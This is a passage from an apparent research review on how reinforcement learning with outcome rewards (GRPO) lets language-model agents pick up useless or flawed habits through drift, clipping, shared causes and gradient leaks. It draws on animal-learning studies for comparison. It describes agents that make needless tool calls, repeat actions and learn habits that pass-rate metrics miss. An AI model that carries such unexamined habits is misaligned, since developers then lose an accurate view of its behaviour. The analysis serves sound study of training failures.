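A neutral act gets no push on average, but a single update can still move it. Suppose that at some point in a task a model performs a neutral act with probability $q$, and that $B_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ contains the act and 0 if it does not. The average push on the log-odds of the act from $N$ attempts is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (B_i - q)\,\hat{A}_i$$

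where $\hat{A}_i$ is the attempt's advantage. For a neutral act $g$ averages zero, but its variance is not zero. Each $B_i - q$ has a variance of $q(1-q)$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage equal to 1 in any group that contains both passes and failures. The variance of the push is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

With coin-toss rewards this is very slightly too high, because a group contributes nothing when all its tosses come out the same. This happens in about one in 33,000 groups of 16.

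Let $\eta$ be the distance that one unit of push moves the log-odds, which depends on the learning rate. After $T$ updates, the typical distance from the starting point is about

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{T\,q(1-q)}{N}}$$

as long as $q$ has not changed much. This is drift. For illustration, let $\eta = 1$, with 200 updates of 128 attempts each. An act that starts at 50% will typically move by 0.625 in log-odds, which takes it to about 35% or 65%. Halving the learning rate halves this movement. So does making each batch four times as large, if the number of updates stays the same. AdamW's rescaling makes the relation to batch size less tidy in practice.

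Drift hardly affects rare acts, because the model performs them too seldom for chance coincidences with reward to add up. With the same settings, an act that starts at a probability of 0.1% typically moves by only 0.04 in log-odds, to 0.104% or 0.096%.

Drift can make a habit common, but the derivation does not show that the habit becomes permanent. In their study of clipping and random reward, Chen and colleagues calculated how a small unclipped update changes a choice between two options on average. The update tends to make the choice more one-sided when the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and more even when the probability is above that.

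### How clipping favours common behaviour

Drift has no preferred direction, but clipping can give it one. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, the model generates a batch of answers and the training program then makes eight updates from them. If a token has a positive advantage, the program stops raising its probability once it is 20% above its value at the start of the batch. If the advantage is negative, the program stops lowering the probability once it is 20% below that value. The limits affect common and rare tokens differently:

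| Probability at the start of the batch | The update stops raising it at | The update stops lowering it at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02, which it can never reach | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

When random reward happens to favor a common token, the token's probability can keep rising, whereas a rare token's probability soon reaches the upper limit. The lower limit helps rare tokens by keeping their probability from falling far when random reward happens to disfavor them.

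Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the upper and lower clipping limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are; it is zero if the model always picks the same token. They proved, for a simplified model, that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. In their experiments with random reward and both limits set at 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

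The result depends on the model already having strong preferences. In an untrained network, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant. Trained language models, by contrast, often strongly favor one token. One Qwen model gave a single token a probability of at least 99% at 63% of the positions in its answers, and after 360 training steps it did so at 86%.

Models also lose variety when rewards are accurate, partly because training suppresses wrong answers. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), entropy fell steadily when a Qwen3-8B model trained on programming problems with both limits at 20%, and the model did poorly on the test problems. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented this decline in entropy. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit for a model training on mathematics. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but the share of problems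 it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 53.5% to 58.5%.

Clipping could therefore favour the summary in an agent that already writes one in most attempts, even if the summary has no effect on the result. The strength of this bias depends on how often updates reach the clipping limits.

### The dispute over the gains

Drift and clipping explain how random reward can change a model, but not why it would make the model better at mathematics. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) list three competing explanations and consider the question open.

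Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation for the gains from random reward. When they removed its effect, random reward no longer produced reliable gains, and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers stopped rising. But some of their unclipped runs still reached high accuracy, and two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth.

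Chen and colleagues trained the same model with similar settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This comparison isn't decisive, because the unclipped part is noise that tends to cancel over many updates, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise in each update would equal the accumulated noise after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates. Their training runs are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the gains, since accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

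Another possibility is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where random reward gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

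Part of the apparent gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of what it seemed to learn was how to handle that format. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with Latin placeholder text before each problem, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, a gain nearly as large as the one from random reward.

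Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more than memorised answers. In their experiments, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved with random reward, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not improve as much, though it too may have been exposed to the test. However, they report signs that both the Llama model's base model and its teacher had been exposed to MATH-500, so memorisation could have contributed to its improvement.

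They explain why a model's strength matters by counting the credit that correct answers lose when coin flips, rather than a grader, determine the rewards. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the average credit lost, before division by the standard deviation, is $n(G-n)/G$. In a group of 16, that is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Training should therefore be steadier for a strong model. But coin flips give correct answers zero credit on average however strong the model is, so losing less credit does not explain an improvement.

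The newest experiments suggest that the effect of random reward also depends on the stage of training the learner has reached. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into its training data. One version came from the end of general training on web text, and the other from just after the start of a further stage with more carefully chosen, task-focused data. With random reward, the earlier version improved by 4.3 points on average. The later one improved by an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%, because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

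Mao and colleagues then trained both versions on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The number of correct answers that happened to get a reward was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

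In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one OLMo version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, its score never exceeded 23%. Since there was no problem to solve, training must have acted on a general way of answering such prompts. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

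Drift may account for some of these gains. A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy has much more room to rise than to fall, so random changes can raise the average even if they help and harm equally often. The results were erratic, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across twelve versions from the later stage of training.

Researchers disagree about whether the model wrote more code, recalled stored answers or followed the format more reliably, but in each explanation it drew on something it had learned earlier rather than learning mathematics from the random reward. Most of this evidence comes from short mathematics problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Applying these findings to agents that work for hundreds of steps is an inference.

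### Animals that fall back on old habits

Animal trainers have also found that reward can bring out behaviour they were not trying to train. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a raccoon they taught to put coins in a box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it began rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, sometimes for minutes, much as raccoons handle food in the wild. The rubbing got worse with time, although it brought no food and delayed the meal. Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" did this well for weeks, then began dropping the coins and rooting at them on the way. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet.

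The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. The behavior of one pig after another shifted in much the same direction, towards what the species normally does with food, so this was not drift in the statistical sense.

Pigeons do something similar with signals. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds before giving pigeons food, and the birds began to peck the key even though the food came whether or not they pecked. David and Harriet Williams then arranged for any peck at the lit key to cancel the food, but their pigeons still pecked on many trials. Psychologists call this tendency to approach and handle a signal for reward *sign-tracking*. The form of the behaviour depends on the reward. Jenkins and Bruce Moore found in 1973 that pigeons pecked a signal for food with the beak movements of eating, and a signal for water with those of drinking.

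In these experiments, as in the random-reward studies, the extra behaviour came from habits the learner already had, and the situation determined which of them appeared. The instruction to solve a mathematics problem played a similar role for Mao and colleagues' model, since random reward improved it only when the instruction was present.

The comparison fails when the behaviour reduces the learner's reward. Food and its signals directly trigger rubbing, rooting and pecking, so these acts can persist even when they lose the animal food. GRPO has no such mechanism, and its average update makes any act that lowers the chance of success less likely.

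### People who follow instructions

Research on how people follow instructions may be a closer match, because a language model also gets its task in words. In 1966, Arnold Kaufman, Alan Baron and Rosemarie Kopp paid people for responses on a schedule in which rewards became available at unpredictable times, about a minute apart, so responding fast gained them very little. Everyone had the same schedule, but people who were falsely told that the reward depended on the number of responses responded very fast, while those told that it came after a fixed time responded slowly. Psychologists call behaviour that follows a verbal description *rule-governed*.

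People can stop following such rules when doing so leads to losses. Mark Galizio reported in 1979 that people who turned a handle to avoid losing money kept following inaccurate instructions as long as this cost them nothing, but stopped once it lost them money.

Instructed people can miss the real schedule partly because they rarely try anything other than what they were told. An agent whose prompt tells it to finish with a summary is in the same position, since GRPO is slow to correct a habit that appears in nearly every attempt. The habit may then carry over to prompts that do not ask for a summary, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

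The resemblance has limits. A person may keep following a rule because they believe it or want to please the experimenter, whereas GRPO can leave an instructed habit in place simply because the agent's attempts don't vary in whether they include it. Developers could test this by forcing the agent to skip the summary in half of its training attempts. If the summary wastes turns that the agent needs, the habit should then weaken much faster.

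### What random reward predicts about agents

Training agents on outcomes should mostly make their existing incidental habits more frequent. Chance can greatly change how often an agent does something fairly common, but it barely affects rare acts, and clipping tends to favour whatever is already common. A coding agent that wrote summaries in half of its attempts before training might therefore come to write them in nearly all of them. It is much less likely to develop an arbitrary new ritual, such as creating an empty folder before each edit.

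The prediction applies only to useless behaviour. Training makes a rare but helpful act more likely each time it occurs, and this effect grows as the act becomes more common. Park and colleagues note that studies conflict on whether this kind of training can give models new abilities, but a new ability would not contradict the prediction.

To test the prediction, researchers would have to define the prior repertoire before training begins. A language model is trained on descriptions of almost everything people do on computers, so if the repertoire includes anything the model could write, no result could count against the prediction. For a stricter test, researchers would record several thousand attempts by the untrained agent at the same kind of task and count how often each act occurs. They would then train several copies with different random draws and block habits to find the ones that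 do not affect the pass rate. If most of the common useless habits in the trained copies had occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the original attempts, the prediction would be wrong.

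## How useless behaviour spreads alongside useful behaviour

When an agent chooses whether to perform a useless act from a given starting text, training on average neither encourages nor discourages the act, because performing it does not change the chance of success. The act can still become more common for reasons other than chance. Training may strengthen an earlier choice that tends to lead to it. Training may also strengthen a similar useful act, which can make the useless one more likely too, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many acts.

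### Acts that share a cause with success

Suppose a coding agent settles on an approach early in each attempt. In half of its attempts, it works carefully and reads the code before changing anything. In the other half, it makes a quick guess. Careful attempts pass 60% of the time and hasty ones 40%. The agent also writes an unneeded summary file in 80% of its careful attempts and 20% of its hasty ones. The file has no effect on the tests, but 56% of attempts with a summary pass, compared with 44% of those without.

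Training favours careful work because careful work is more likely to succeed, and this makes summaries more common too. If 80% of careful attempts and 20% of other attempts include a summary, then raising the share of careful attempts from 50% to 90% raises the share of attempts with a summary from 50% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. This happens because the agent is careful more often, even though it is no more likely to write a summary when it is careful than it was before.

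Skill, like care, can spread a useless behaviour. An agent that writes summaries only after finding the bug will write more of them as it gets better at finding bugs. But this happens only if training can change whatever causes both the summaries and the success. If summaries accompany success only because the agent tends to write them on easy tasks, they won't spread, since training doesn't make the tasks easier.

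Behaviour can spread only so far by this route. In the example, summaries can't rise above 80% of attempts, however careful the agent becomes. To check for a common cause, developers could save careful attempts up to the point where the agent decides whether to write a summary, then compare the model's probability of writing one at that point before and after training. If that probability has stayed the same while summaries have become more common overall, the agent is reaching that point more often. Phrases like "let me check", which became more common in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, may have spread this way, as part of a style of reasoning that helped the models.

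### Credit that leaks to similar acts

The size of a leak depends on how similar the two acts are to the network. For a small update, training on act $a$ in context $s$ changes the log-probability of act $b$ in context $s'$ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid s') \approx \eta\,\hat{A}\; g(a,s)\cdot g(b,s')$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the first act. Each $g$ is the gradient of one act's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the second act receives some of the first act's credit. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the second act receives none of it.

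Rerunning tests is a likely example. The agent uses the same command whether or not the code has changed since the last run, and the surrounding text is similar, so useful and useless reruns probably produce similar gradients.

Suppose that 20% of any change in the log-odds of a useful rerun leaks to idle reruns, and that training raises the probability of a useful rerun from 50% to 99%, an increase of 4.6 in log-odds. The probability of an idle rerun would then rise to about 71% if it also started at 50%, but only to about 2.5% if it started at 1%. Leaks, like drift, have little effect on acts that the agent rarely performs.

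### Generalisation in animals

Psychologists have studied two similar effects. One is *stimulus generalisation*, which *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* defines as an animal responding to stimuli that physically resemble the one present when it learned. Ivan Pavlov, for example, gave a dog food after showing it a luminous circle but not after a square. According to *SSCC TD*, which simulates the experiment on a computer, the dog at first salivated at both shapes, but with enough training it salivated only at the circle.

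In *response generalisation*, rewarding one response makes similar responses more frequent even if they never earn anything. Some psychologists call this response induction, but Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, use that term only for changes that follow the loss or worsening of reward. They gave six rats a row of five levers, and only the middle one produced condensed milk. The rats mostly pressed the middle lever, and their other presses tended to fall on a lever next to it. A light flashed only for presses on the middle lever, but two rats still pressed the side levers fairly often, while the other four rarely did. Escobar and Bruner, whose rats had seven levers, also found that presses became rarer with distance from the working lever.

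An agent's needless test run corresponds to stimulus generalisation, because it is the same act in a similar situation. Opening a file with almost the same name as the one that mattered would be closer to response generalisation. The formula for the leak covers both because it compares acts together with their contexts.

When Benavides and colleagues let six other rats earn milk on any of the five levers, the rats settled into different patterns. One pressed the lever at one end almost exclusively, and others divided their presses between two levers. Developers could look for similar differences by training several copies of an agent with different random seeds. Useless acts that spread in only a few copies probably do so by drift, while those that spread in every copy need a systematic explanation, such as a leak, a common cause or a bias from clipping.

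### Gradient coupling in household tasks

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Coupling*, a revised version of their paper on reward miscalibration, argue that leaks between similar acts explain why GRPO can strengthen flawed actions. They begin with a lemma about an action that the agent takes with probability $q$ and that adds $r$ to the risk of failure. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, its expected advantage, weighted by how often it occurs, is

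$$-q(1-q)\,r$$

This matches the earlier formula for the expected push, with $-r$ as the contingency, so outcome-only training should discourage flawed actions unless reinforcement from elsewhere also affects them.

The correction is strongest when the agent takes the action half the time ($q = 0.5$). For an action that adds ten percentage points to the risk of failure ($r = 0.1$), the correction is 0.025 at that point, 0.009 at $q = 0.9$, and 0.001 at $q = 0.99$. Below 50%, the correction grows as the action becomes more common. Above 50%, which Liu and colleagues call the danger zone, it shrinks, so a steady leak from similar useful actions can push the action's probability towards 1. The range below 50% is safe only if the leak is small, because the correction never exceeds $r/4$.

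When a useless act does no harm, $r = 0$ and the correction is zero at every probability, so even a small leak raises the act's probability and nothing brings it back down.

To show that leaks occur, the researchers recorded a model's actions in ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks. They took a single training step on one recorded action and measured the probabilities of others, which shifted noticeably. They also compared gradients from successful and failed samples. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, the similarities between gradients from trained and held-out types of task were:

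| Tasks | Success and success | Success and failure | Failure and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.26 | 0.17–0.19 | 0.27 |
| ScienceWorld (school science in text) | 0.85 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.80 |
| ALFWorld | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.91 |

In ALFWorld, the gradient from a successful sample was about as similar to the gradient from a failed sample as to the gradient from another successful one. This is plausible because successive prompts in such a task differ little and the agent has few actions to choose from. Pavlov's dog learned to tell a circle from a square, but the similarity between gradients for good and bad actions did not fall during GRPO training.

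Leaks also help agents. Training with GRPO raised the model's success rate from 34.8% to 92.9% on the kinds of ALFWorld tasks it trained on, and from 20.7% to 48.1% on two kinds it never trained on. Much of what the model learned therefore carried over, but habits that carried over also caused some of its failures. An agent that had learned to pick up an apple and heat it in the microwave still headed for the microwave when told to cool the apple in the fridge.

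A common flaw was that the agent repeated its previous action or a loop of actions, which other studies of agents have also found. In the paper's earlier version, repeated actions that the model chose very consistently became more common during training, as the danger zone predicts for an action that is already probable.

These measurements do not prove what causes the repetition. The lemma treats the added risk as fixed, although it can change as the agent learns to work around a habit. Another theorem assumes that a constant share of the credit for a useful action leaks to a flawed one. Under that assumption, the flawed action can keep becoming more common until the useful one is so common that training does little more to increase it. In practice, the share that leaks varies with the context and changes during training.

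The similarities may also make the leak look larger than it is. They compare averages over many samples, and averaging removes the differences between individual actions, leaving shared features such as the format of the response. GRPO also gives no net push to features that passing and failing attempts share, provided the attempts are equally long. A similarity of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a bad action receives 90% of a good action's credit. Only credit for the features that distinguish passing attempts from failing ones leaks, so an idle rerun gains only if it resembles those features.

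As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also rewarded the agent for judging correctly whether recorded actions were good or bad. Success on the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 48.1% to 57.2%, the agent repeated itself less often, and the gradients of good and bad actions became less similar. However, one of their rules labelled an action as bad if the agent later returned to the same situation, and another language model supplied further labels. The extra training therefore taught the agent directly to recognise loops, and would probably have reduced repetition even if gradient coupling was not the cause of that repetition.

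### Tags that trigger needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that could search the web and run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions that a search could help to answer, and half were mathematics problems suited to Python. In each training run, the researchers added an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind and to none of the other kind. The reward depended only on the final answer.

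Three tags had some connection with searching: a made-up web-index label, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. In these runs the tags appeared only on factual questions. The researchers then gave the trained models mathematics problems with and without the tag and compared how often they searched. Some problems came from DeepMath, the collection that supplied the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school word problems the models had not trained on.

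| Tag on the factual questions in training | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 to +1.5 | +1.4 to +1.8 |
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Three tags about programming | +0.1 to +3.5 | 0.0 to +0.5 |

With the web-index label, the model's search rate on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a reward based on final answers would barely differ between the two. The answer-format instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, a larger drop than the extra searches alone could explain.

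Nothing in GRPO training discouraged this habit. The label appeared only where searching was useful, so searching after the label did raise the chance of success. The model never saw the label on a mathematics problem during training, so it could not learn that searching was pointless there. This is stimulus generalisation, with the label as part of the stimulus.

The reverse arrangement had little effect. The researchers put tags about programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the mathematics problems and counted Python calls on factual questions. Two of the tags changed the rate by less than one percentage point on questions from the same collection as the training questions. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but the same tag raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without tags.

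Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, concluding that a tag becomes attached to a tool only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. Over 30 training updates, the model's accuracy on factual questions in one set of checks rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

The leak formula suggests that the strength of the habit depends on how much the agent learned during training rather than on how capable it ended up. A tag can share credit only when training is strengthening the act that accompanies it, and there was probably little such credit in the mathematics runs. A model that already searched expertly before training might therefore pick up only a weak habit. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the one based on capability, because the model's factual accuracy was both higher and still rising.

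Swapping the tags showed that a tag's meaning matters as well. When the programming tags went on the factual questions, which the model learned well, they produced few needless searches on mathematics problems (last row of the table). The search tags had little effect in the other direction, on the mathematics problems. Before training, the search tags hardly changed how often the model searched, so the habit came from training. But it formed much more readily when the tag was already related to searching.

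The researchers also varied what share of the questions with the answer-format instruction were factual. When at least 80% were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 to 21.7 points. At 70% or below, it raised the rate by at most 2.1 points. The researchers suggest there may be a threshold, but they trained only one model per setting, so its position is uncertain.

Finally, they had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every needless one. A correct answer with two needless searches therefore scored zero. The effect of the tags disappeared. The model searched on 0.2% of GSM8K problems both with and without the web-index label, and answered 92.8% of the labelled ones correctly.

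It is less clear why the penalty worked. Training still included no mathematics problems with a search tag, so the penalty could not have punished needless searches on such problems. The agent may have learned to judge whether a search was necessary, or simply to search less. Yang and colleagues report accuracy with the penalty only for mathematics, where searching doesn't help. Accuracy and search rates on factual questions would show whether the agent had also given up useful searches.

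### Cues that an agent's own routine creates

The researchers planted the misleading cue in that experiment, but in policy confounding the agent's own routine creates it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates this with a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It must walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end, and gets +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step.

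At first the agent has to remember the signal to choose correctly. Then it develops a routine, such as taking the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its position now shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal for the rest of the walk without losing any reward. The route began as an incidental habit and now serves as its memory of the signal, as the plan file did for the coding agent.

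To expose the habit, the researchers put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. They trained agents with PPO, the method that GRPO adapts, and tested them on the ice at intervals. Early in training, the agents improved in both the ordinary maze and the icy one. Only after they had become good at the task and committed to particular routes did their scores on the ice fall, because they chose the goal that matched their position.

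Suau and colleagues cite similar findings in video games, where agents used the game's timer or the clouds in the background to decide what to do. An agent that plays a level the same way every time is always in the same place when a given cloud appears, so it can use the cloud as a cue until something disrupts the routine.

More varied experience weakens such cues. Agents that learned from their last 100,000 experiences, collected under many earlier versions of their behaviour, coped with the ice. Agents that learned from only their last 10,000 got worse as training went on. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also protected the PPO agents in this maze, but random noise was not enough in the corridor with the key and the door.

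GRPO usually trains on attempts by a recent version of the model, and those attempts often become less varied as training continues. Reward can also narrow an animal's behaviour. Benavides and colleagues describe an experiment by Antonitis in which rats earned food by poking their noses anywhere along a 50-centimetre slot. As the rats kept earning food, the location of their pokes varied less and less, even though every location worked.

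In *Breaking Habits*, where agents trained on advantages coped better off their usual path, Suau traces this protection to a formula for the advantage of an action $a$ in a situation $s$:

$$(1 - P)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

Among the cases that look the same to the agent, $P$ is the share that consist of situation $s$ and action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return in those cases, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return in the others. The more common a case is, the closer its advantage gets to zero.

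In the corridor, an agent next to the door gets a return of 1 if it moves right with the key and 0 if it moves right without it. If the agent looks only at its position and has been acting at random, the advantage of moving right is +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. If it has instead been choosing the best action 90% of the time, it nearly always has the key by then, and the advantages are +0.006 and −0.994. Another success therefore hardly changes the agent, but a failure still has almost its full effect.

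The rare failure still has to occur, though, and at that stage the agent reaches the door without the key less than about once in a thousand visits. Rescaling the advantages can also remove the protection. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes small advantages large again, and agents trained this way failed in the altered corridor. Suau suspects that this rescaling also explains why the PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed on the ice. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation within each group, so it may also weaken the protection. All of these tests used tiny grid worlds, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

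An agent that keeps notes between tasks can fall into the same loop without further training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) points out that a false pattern in an agent's memory can shape its next actions, and that the record of those actions then enters memory as new evidence. Suppose an agent notes that it wrote a plan file and passed. It writes a plan next time because of the note, passes for some other reason, and saves a second note that seems to confirm the first.

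### Why delay matters less

Under basic GRPO, useless acts can spread through a common cause or a leak regardless of how close they are to the reward. A common cause spreads useless acts that accompany effective ways of working. A leak is larger when the useless act closely resembles a useful one and when training strengthens the useful one more. Useless acts should therefore spread most on tasks where the agent is learning fastest, and developers who watch only the pass rate will think the training run is going well.

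This ranking is partly an inference, because none of these experiments varied the delay. It also applies less well to training that uses a discount or an inaccurate critic, since either can give late actions extra weight.

In the running example, similarity and delay lead to opposite predictions. A steep delay gradient favours the summary file, whereas similarity favours idle test runs and rereadings in the middle of the attempt, because they closely resemble acts that help to find and fix the bug. The summary file doesn't resemble any useful act in this task, but it could still spread if careful attempts happen to include it more often.

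Developers could compare the predictions by saving several hundred points where the agent could make a useless test run, some early in the attempts and some late. At each point, they would measure the probability of that run before and after training, and how similar its gradient was to that of a useful run. If similarity matters more than timing, the probability should rise most where the gradients are most similar, and the increases should be about as large at step 30 as at step 190.

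## Conditioned reinforcers and rewards for intermediate steps

Animals often work for a long time before they eat, and signals along the way can keep them working. A coding agent also gets signals, such as a test that passes partway through a task. Whether such a signal strengthens the steps before it depends on how developers train the agent.

### How a signal comes to reinforce

In the 1930s the psychologist John B. Wolfe taught chimpanzees at Yale to exchange white poker chips for grapes. He also gave them a machine that produced a grape each time they lifted its handle. Later, each lift produced a chip instead, which they could trade for a grape. According to a 1947 account in Natural History's *Pick from the Past*, the chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes and would lift very heavy weights to get them. Wolfe also found that they would wait much longer for food if they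 got a chip at once and could keep it while they waited.

The chips had become conditioned reinforcers. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* gives the usual explanation, which is that a neutral stimulus, such as the sound of a clicker, becomes reinforcing because it has accompanied food. The strictest test for a conditioned reinforcer is whether an animal will learn a new response that produces only that stimulus.

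In a *chained schedule*, a signal marks each stage of the work. A pigeon might peck a red key until it turns green, then peck the green key until food arrives. Because green has come just before food many times, the change to green can reward the pecks on red. In one experiment with two-stage chains, a signal that reliably predicted food could increase pecking across the whole chain, although the total wait for food was held constant, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*.

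Even a very brief signal can help. In 1966 Roger Kelleher had pigeons complete many timed stages of pecking for each delivery of food. Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned reinforcement in second-order schedules* describes how a light flashed for 0.7 seconds at the end of each stage and whenever food came. The flashes kept the birds working through long stretches without food.

Signals can also weaken responding. In chains of about five stages, each with its own key colour, pigeons often nearly stop pecking in the early stages. They peck more steadily if the key stays the same colour throughout. Food never comes soon after the first colour, so that colour mainly signals that food is a long way off.

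### Do signals strengthen behaviour or point the way?

Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction theory, from 1969, makes a signal's value depend on how much closer food is once the signal appears. Suppose a pigeon can peck two keys, each of which eventually produces its own signal, followed by food. If $T$ is the average time to food from the start of the choice, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times from each signal to food, the share of pecks on the first key should be

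$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{T - t_1}{(T - t_1) + (T - t_2)}$$

Suppose a signal arrives after 30 seconds on average, and food follows one signal by 10 seconds and the other by 30. Then $T = 30 + 20 = 50$ seconds, and the bird should make 40/60, or two thirds, of its pecks on the key with the shorter delay. If the signals take 150 seconds to arrive, $T$ is 170 seconds and the preference should shrink to 53%, because both signals now reduce the expected wait for food by nearly the same amount. Fantino found that preferences did weaken when the choice phase grew longer.

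Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, found a result that delay-reduction theory cannot explain. Their pigeons pecked a central key that could produce food in some periods but not in others, and the two kinds of period looked the same. Pecking either of two side keys could briefly turn on a light that appeared only in the food periods, but it had no effect on the food. When one side key produced the light more often than the other, the birds pecked it correspondingly more. The theory has no term for how often a signal occurs when the rate of food stays the same.

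The finding fits the idea that signals strengthen behaviour much as food does. But a pigeon might also peck the more productive key because that key more often shows whether food is available. Timothy Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, favoured the second explanation, which he called a signpost account. If signals strengthened responses, then responses that produced more or better signals should be harder to disrupt, for example by feeding the animal beforehand. Experiments that varied the signals found no such effect.

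Ben Williams, another behavioural psychologist, defended conditioned reinforcement in the 1990s, arguing that other effects of a signal could not explain all the results. A 2015 experiment with pigeons, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, partly supports each side. When tokens arrived at the same times as before but no longer depended on the birds' behaviour, responding fell, but it stopped only when the experimenters removed the tokens altogether. So the birds responded partly to get tokens and partly because tokens were present.

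### Marking a choice

A signal can help an animal learn from a late reward even if the signal has never been paired with food. In 1979 David Lieberman and colleagues trained rats to choose one side of a maze, with a delay of at least a minute before the food. Rats learned to choose correctly if the experimenter picked them up right after the choice, but not if they were left alone. A burst of noise or light right after the choice also worked. The event followed both right and wrong choices, so the rats could not have used it to tell which choice was right. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that a striking event *marks* the choice in memory, making the rat more likely to connect the choice with the food when it comes.

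This gives another explanation for why Bow Tong Lett's rats learned despite long delays when they waited in their home cages. Lett had to pick them up to move them there, and the handling may have mattered more than the lack of competing events in the cage. The handling would also explain why the rats did worse when she first left them in the alley for a minute, since it then came too late to mark the choice.

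### What plays the part of a signal in training

A critic works much like a conditioned reinforcer. At each step, the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t$, measures how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. Even though no reward arrives in the middle of a task, a signal that raises the critic's prediction of future reward causes a positive error, which strengthens the action that produced the signal.

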